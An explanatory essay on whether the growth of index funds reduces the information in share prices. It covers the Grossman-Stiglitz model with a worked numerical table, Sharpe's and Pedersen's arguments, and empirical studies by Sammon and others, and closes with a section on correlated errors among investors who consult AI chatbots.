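*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) is the standard statement of this worry. Research costs money. If prices revealed everything researchers knew, anyone could learn it for free by looking at the price, so nobody would pay for research and prices would have nothing to reveal. Prices must therefore leave out enough information to reward researchers for their work. Fama had listed free information among the conditions that would make prices fully efficient, and Grossman and Stiglitz argue that it is necessary.

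In their model, a share will turn out to be worth $\theta + \varepsilon$. Research can discover $\theta$, at a cost of $c$ per investor, but not $\varepsilon$. The ratio of their variances, $n = \sigma_\theta^2/\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, measures how much research can find out. A fraction $\lambda$ of investors pay for the research, and the rest see only the price. All investors dislike risk to the same degree, $a$. The number of shares for sale per investor varies at random, with standard deviation $\sigma_x$. Because of this noise, a high price may mean that researchers found good news or that few shares happened to be for sale.

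Investors move between the two groups until neither is better off. When few people do research, it pays well and others take it up. As more do, their trades push more of $\theta$ into the price and the advantage shrinks. It stops shrinking when the advantage is worth exactly $c$, which happens when

$$1 - \rho^2 = \frac{e^{2ac} - 1}{n}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{a\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2\,\sigma_x}{\sigma_\theta}\sqrt{\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

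Here $\rho^2$ is the squared correlation between the price and $\theta$. At 1, investors can learn everything that research can find from the price, and at 0 they can learn none of it.

Suppose both parts of the value have a standard deviation of $10, $\sigma_x$ is 20 shares, and $a$ is 0.001. Someone with this $a$ would pay about $5 to avoid a coin toss to win or lose $100.

| Cost of research | Investors who pay for it | Share of $\theta$'s variance that the price reveals |
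|---|---|---|
| $50 | 58% | 89% |
| $100 | 38% | 78% |
| $200 | 20% | 51% |
| $300 | 9% | 18% |
| $350 | none | none |

A researcher who pays $100 can estimate the share's value with a standard deviation of $10. A follower who reads the price has a standard deviation of $11.05, and someone who does neither has one of about $14. The follower therefore gets most of the researcher's reduction in uncertainty without paying the $100.

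The formula for $\rho^2$ contains no noise term. If the noise doubles, the share of investors who do research rises from 38% to 75%, and the price is exactly as informative as before. In Kyle's model, too, the amount of noise doesn't affect how informative the price is. With no noise, the market has no stable state, because research would be unprofitable if anyone did it and profitable if no one did.

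### Why following pays

In 1991 the economist William Sharpe made a case for index funds that does not depend on whether prices are right. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, quotes Sharpe's case and disputes part of it. Sharpe calls investors passive if they hold every security in the market in proportion to its value, and active otherwise.

Suppose a market is worth $100 billion, passive investors hold $30 billion of it, and it returns 8%, or $8 billion, in a year. Passive investors earn 8%, or $2.4 billion. The other $5.6 billion goes to active investors, who hold $70 billion, so they also earn 8% on average. But active investors pay more for research and trading. If passive investing costs 0.1% a year and active investing costs 1%, passive investors earn 7.9% after costs and active investors earn 7% on average. This fits Jensen's finding that mutual funds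 roughly matched the market before costs and fell behind after them.

The arithmetic concerns the average active investor, so some can beat the market every year, provided that others trail it. Sharpe's active group includes everyone who trades on a whim or picks shares badly, so professionals as a group could beat the market at the expense of amateurs.

Pedersen, who is also a principal at the investment firm AQR, accepts all this but points out that Sharpe assumes passive investors never need to trade. Real ones do, because companies issue new shares, buy back old ones, and join or leave indices. Suppose index funds ask for 30% of every new share issue. When an issue is cheap, active investors also ask for a lot of it, so everyone gets less than they wanted, and the funds buy the rest later at a higher price. When an issue is too expensive, active investors stay away and the funds get all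 the shares they asked for. Active investors can therefore earn more than passive ones even before costs.

How much more is unclear. Index funds used to pay extra for companies joining the S&P 500, because the price rose when the index provider announced the change. In Rational Reminder's *How are Passive Investors Affecting the Stock Market?*, a podcast interview, the Harvard economist Marco Sammon reports that this rise has fallen to about zero. One reason is that many companies now move up from an index of medium-sized firms, so the funds that track that index sell as the others buy. Another is that banks try to guess the additions up to a year ahead, so the funds may still pay extra, but at a time when nobody is measuring it. Pedersen expects the gains from such trading to be modest, and he calls the cheap index fund one of the most investor-friendly inventions in finance. Sharpe's advice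 still holds for a single saver without special knowledge.

### A return without an explanation

An index investor can do well for decades without knowing why. Someone who held an American index fund from the start of 2023 owned Nvidia while its price rose almost tenfold, whatever they thought of AI. They earned this gain by bearing the risk of owning shares, and it doesn't show that they understood chips.

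Grossman had already drawn the distinction in a 1976 paper described by Knowledge at Wharton. When prices are noisy, he wrote, some traders badly want to know why a price is unusually high, and "It is not enough for traders to observe only prices." Index investors don't need to know why, because nothing they do depends on the answer. But someone deciding whether to stock up on food in February 2020, or whether to train as a programmer in 2026, does need to know, and a fund that returns 7.9% doesn't help with either decision.

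Index funds are also more passive than the followers in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. Those followers learn from the price and hold fewer shares when it looks too high. An index fund holds the same fraction of a company at $50 as at $500, so it relies on the price without helping to keep it right.

### How much money follows

Sammon told Rational Reminder in 2024 that index funds owned about 16% of the American stock market, up from about 2% twenty years earlier. That figure leaves out pension funds and other large investors who copy an index themselves. He and Alex Chinco found a way to count them. Anyone tracking an index closely has to trade on the day the index's membership changes, preferably in the auction that sets the closing price. If a company makes up 0.01% of the index and $500 million of its shares trade in that auction, about $5 trillion is tracking the index.

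Sammon (2022), in *Passive Ownership and Price Informativeness*, gives an example from June 2020, when the telecoms supplier Lumentum moved from one Russell index to another. About 1.5 million of its shares traded on an ordinary day, and index funds needed to trade another 2.5 million. The actual volume was 12.6 million, which is 8.6 million more than ordinary trading and index funds would account for together. Chinco and Sammon attribute trading of this kind mostly to investors who track the index without using a fund, and they estimate the passive share of the market at 33.5%. That estimate probably includes some money that active managers keep close to the index.

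### Whether others take up the slack

Grossman and Stiglitz's model suggests that none of this should matter much. In the example where research costs $100, 37.5% of investors are researchers. If some of them switch to index funds, the price reveals less, research becomes more valuable, and other investors start doing research in their place. The price stays just as informative until more than 62.5% of all investors are in index funds, when no other investors are left to replace the researchers who switch. If 80% were in index funds, the remaining 20% would all do research and the price would reveal 50% of what research can find, down from 78%.

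Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche (2024), in *How Competitive is the Stock Market?*, measured how far this replacement goes. They look at each investor's *elasticity*, roughly the percentage by which the investor adds to a holding when the price falls by 1%. An index fund's elasticity is zero. They assume that an investor trades more aggressively when the rest of the market trades less so:

$$E_i = \bar{E}_i - \chi\,E_{\text{market}}$$

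Here $\bar{E}_i$ reflects the investor's own habits and $\chi$ the strength of the reaction to others. If investors start out alike and only a fraction $\alpha$ of them stay active, the market's elasticity changes by a factor of

$$\frac{\alpha\,(1+\chi)}{1+\alpha\chi}$$

If 30% of investors turn passive and $\chi$ is zero, elasticity falls by the full 30%. If $\chi$ is very large, elasticity does not fall, which is what people have in mind when they say that someone will always pick up a $20 bill from the pavement.

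To estimate $\chi$, Haddad and colleagues used the portfolios of large American investors. Each investor faces different rivals in different shares, so the researchers could test whether it reacted more to price where its rivals reacted less. It did, and they estimated $\chi$ at about 3. This implies that the remaining active investors make up for two thirds of the elasticity the market loses when others turn passive. Over twenty years active investing fell by 32%, and by this estimate the market's elasticity fell by 11%. An order from a noise trader would then move a share's price about 12% further than before.

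A separate check that used changes in index membership also found that about a third of the loss remains. But the estimate describes how investors react to prices and does not directly measure what they know. In the version of the model where investors buy information, the price's precision depends on the square of elasticity, so an 11% fall in elasticity would reduce precision by about a fifth. Another influence besides index funds was active investors' own willingness to trade against price moves, which rose until 2007 and then declined, for reasons the model doesn't explain.

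Research is harder to replace than Grossman and Stiglitz assume. In their model, anyone can buy the same finding for the same price. But a fund may lack the staff to study another hundred companies, its clients may forbid it to bet heavily on a single company, or it may face the limits to arbitrage that Burry faced.

### Less in the price before earnings

Sammon measured information more directly, by how much of a company's earnings news was in the price before the announcement. MacKinlay had found nearly half of it there around 1990. Suppose a share gains 5% over the 22 trading days ending on the day of the announcement. If 4 percentage points of the gain came before that day, Sammon's measure is 1.04/1.05, or 0.99. If only 1 point did, it is 1.01/1.05, or 0.96.

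Between the 1990s and the 2010s, this measure fell by about 1.4 points on average. Comparing companies within the same quarter, Sammon found that an extra 15 percentage points of passive ownership went with a 0.7-point fall in the measure, less trading before the announcement, and a 5.9-point increase in the share of the year's volatility that occurred on earnings days.

Companies with more passive ownership may differ in other ways, so he looked for cases where a rule determined who owned the shares. When companies joined the S&P 500, their passive ownership rose by about 1.3 percentage points more than that of similar companies. Passive ownership also rose at companies that narrowly dropped from the index of the thousand largest American firms into the index of the next two thousand, because funds own a larger share of each company in the second index. In both cases, prices reflected less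 news before earnings announcements.

The estimated effect per point of ownership was two to three times as large in these cases as in the ordinary comparison. The ordinary comparison may understate the harm, or changing index may affect a company in ways besides who owns it. In the version published in 2025, Sammon concludes that thirty years of growth in passive ownership reduced the information in prices before earnings announcements by about a quarter of its average level.

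Fewer people seem to research companies that have more passive ownership. A company with 15 percentage points more passive ownership had 1.7 fewer analysts forecasting its earnings, compared with an average of 8.6 analysts. The evidence from downloads of company filings is weaker, because their relation to passive ownership is positive or negative depending on what else Sammon controls for.

He notes that the result covers the 22 days before a scheduled announcement, and that index funds may help information into prices in other ways. They lend out their shares, which makes short selling cheaper, and an investor who likes one technology company can sell a technology fund short to offset industry-wide risk. A shareholder who follows prices loses some of the early hint about earnings, but would know about them by the evening of the announcement in any case.

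### Large companies since 1960

Over longer periods, share prices seem to have become better at predicting earnings. Bai, Philippon and Savov studied this in *Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?* (2013), which they later extended to 2014. For each year, they compared companies in the S&P 500 and estimated how much a higher market value, relative to a company's assets, went with higher earnings one, three and five years later, after allowing for current earnings and industry. They multiplied this estimate by the spread in valuations to measure how much of the variation in future earnings prices predict.

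At three and five years this figure was more than 50% higher in 2010 than in 1960, while at one year it had hardly changed. Prices also became much better predictors of companies' research and development spending. The gains were larger for companies with options traded on their shares, which make it easier to bet against a company.

This is good evidence that people who follow large companies' prices can learn more about the distant future than people could at the start of the period. It is weak evidence about the effect of index funds, because there were hardly any for most of those fifty years. Sammon's figure of 2% refers to about 2004, near the end of the period. The rise in what prices reveal began in 1960 and could easily have continued in spite of index funds.

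The rise may also partly reflect which companies are in the index. Farboodi, Matray and Veldkamp (2017), in *Where Has All the Big Data Gone?*, attribute most of it to S&P 500 companies becoming older and larger, and find that prices of the average public company had become less informative. In the published version, *Where Has All the Data Gone?*, Farboodi, Matray and colleagues (2022) report that prices became more informative for large, fast-growing companies, while those of small companies and companies with low valuations stayed about as informative or became less so. Bai and colleagues had also seen an apparent decline outside the S&P 500, which they attributed to the many new companies that joined the market.

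Economists do not agree on how to measure the information in prices. Some studies use prices to predict company results and others use results to explain prices, and Sammon thinks the two approaches cannot both be right. Buss and Sundaresan find that shares with large passive ownership tend to have more informative prices. They offer a model in which passive ownership leads active investors to acquire more precise information. Together, the studies make a large general loss of information unlikely. Sammon's narrower finding is more secure, because index rules created the differences he studied.

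### Asking the same adviser

In late 2026, an article for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, compared index funds with a new kind of following, in which individuals let a chatbot analyse shares. In *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha*, Alsahli (2026) argues that these individuals could become the next large group of noise traders. Their methods would be sound, but they would all apply them in the same way, and "When they are wrong, they will be wrong together". He gives no data on whether they do trade alike. He concludes that careful stock picking could be profitable again, which his readers would like to be true.

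The concern is still reasonable. Suppose that 10,000 people each estimate a share's value with a typical error of $20. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates is typically off by 20 cents. If they use similar tools and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average is typically off by about $10, and adding another million people would barely help. This can happen without anyone copying other people's trades, as they would in an information cascade. Each person asks a question in private and acts on the answer, so the price looks like the judgement of a crowd even though the errors are partly shared.

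Some laboratory evidence suggests that different models can fail at the same step. In Galanis's hardest markets, agents built on models from several companies missed the same last inference. But those agents were trading with each other in an artificial puzzle, whereas real investors ask different questions and hold different shares.

AI also makes research cheaper, and in Grossman and Stiglitz's model cheaper research makes prices more informative. In the table above, halving the cost from $100 to $50 raises the share of researchers' information that the price reveals from 78% to 89%. But every researcher in the model finds the same thing, and the price can reveal only what they find. If a $50 chatbot replaced the $100 research and found only half as much of the variance, 62% of investors would use it, up from the 38% who did research before. A follower's estimate would still get worse,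 with a standard deviation of $12.88 instead of $11.05.

That outcome would not last if the better research were still for sale. An investor who paid $100 for it would gain an advantage worth about $250, and others would buy it too until the advantage was gone. Whether enough investors would buy it depends on the same reaction that Haddad and colleagues measured for index funds.
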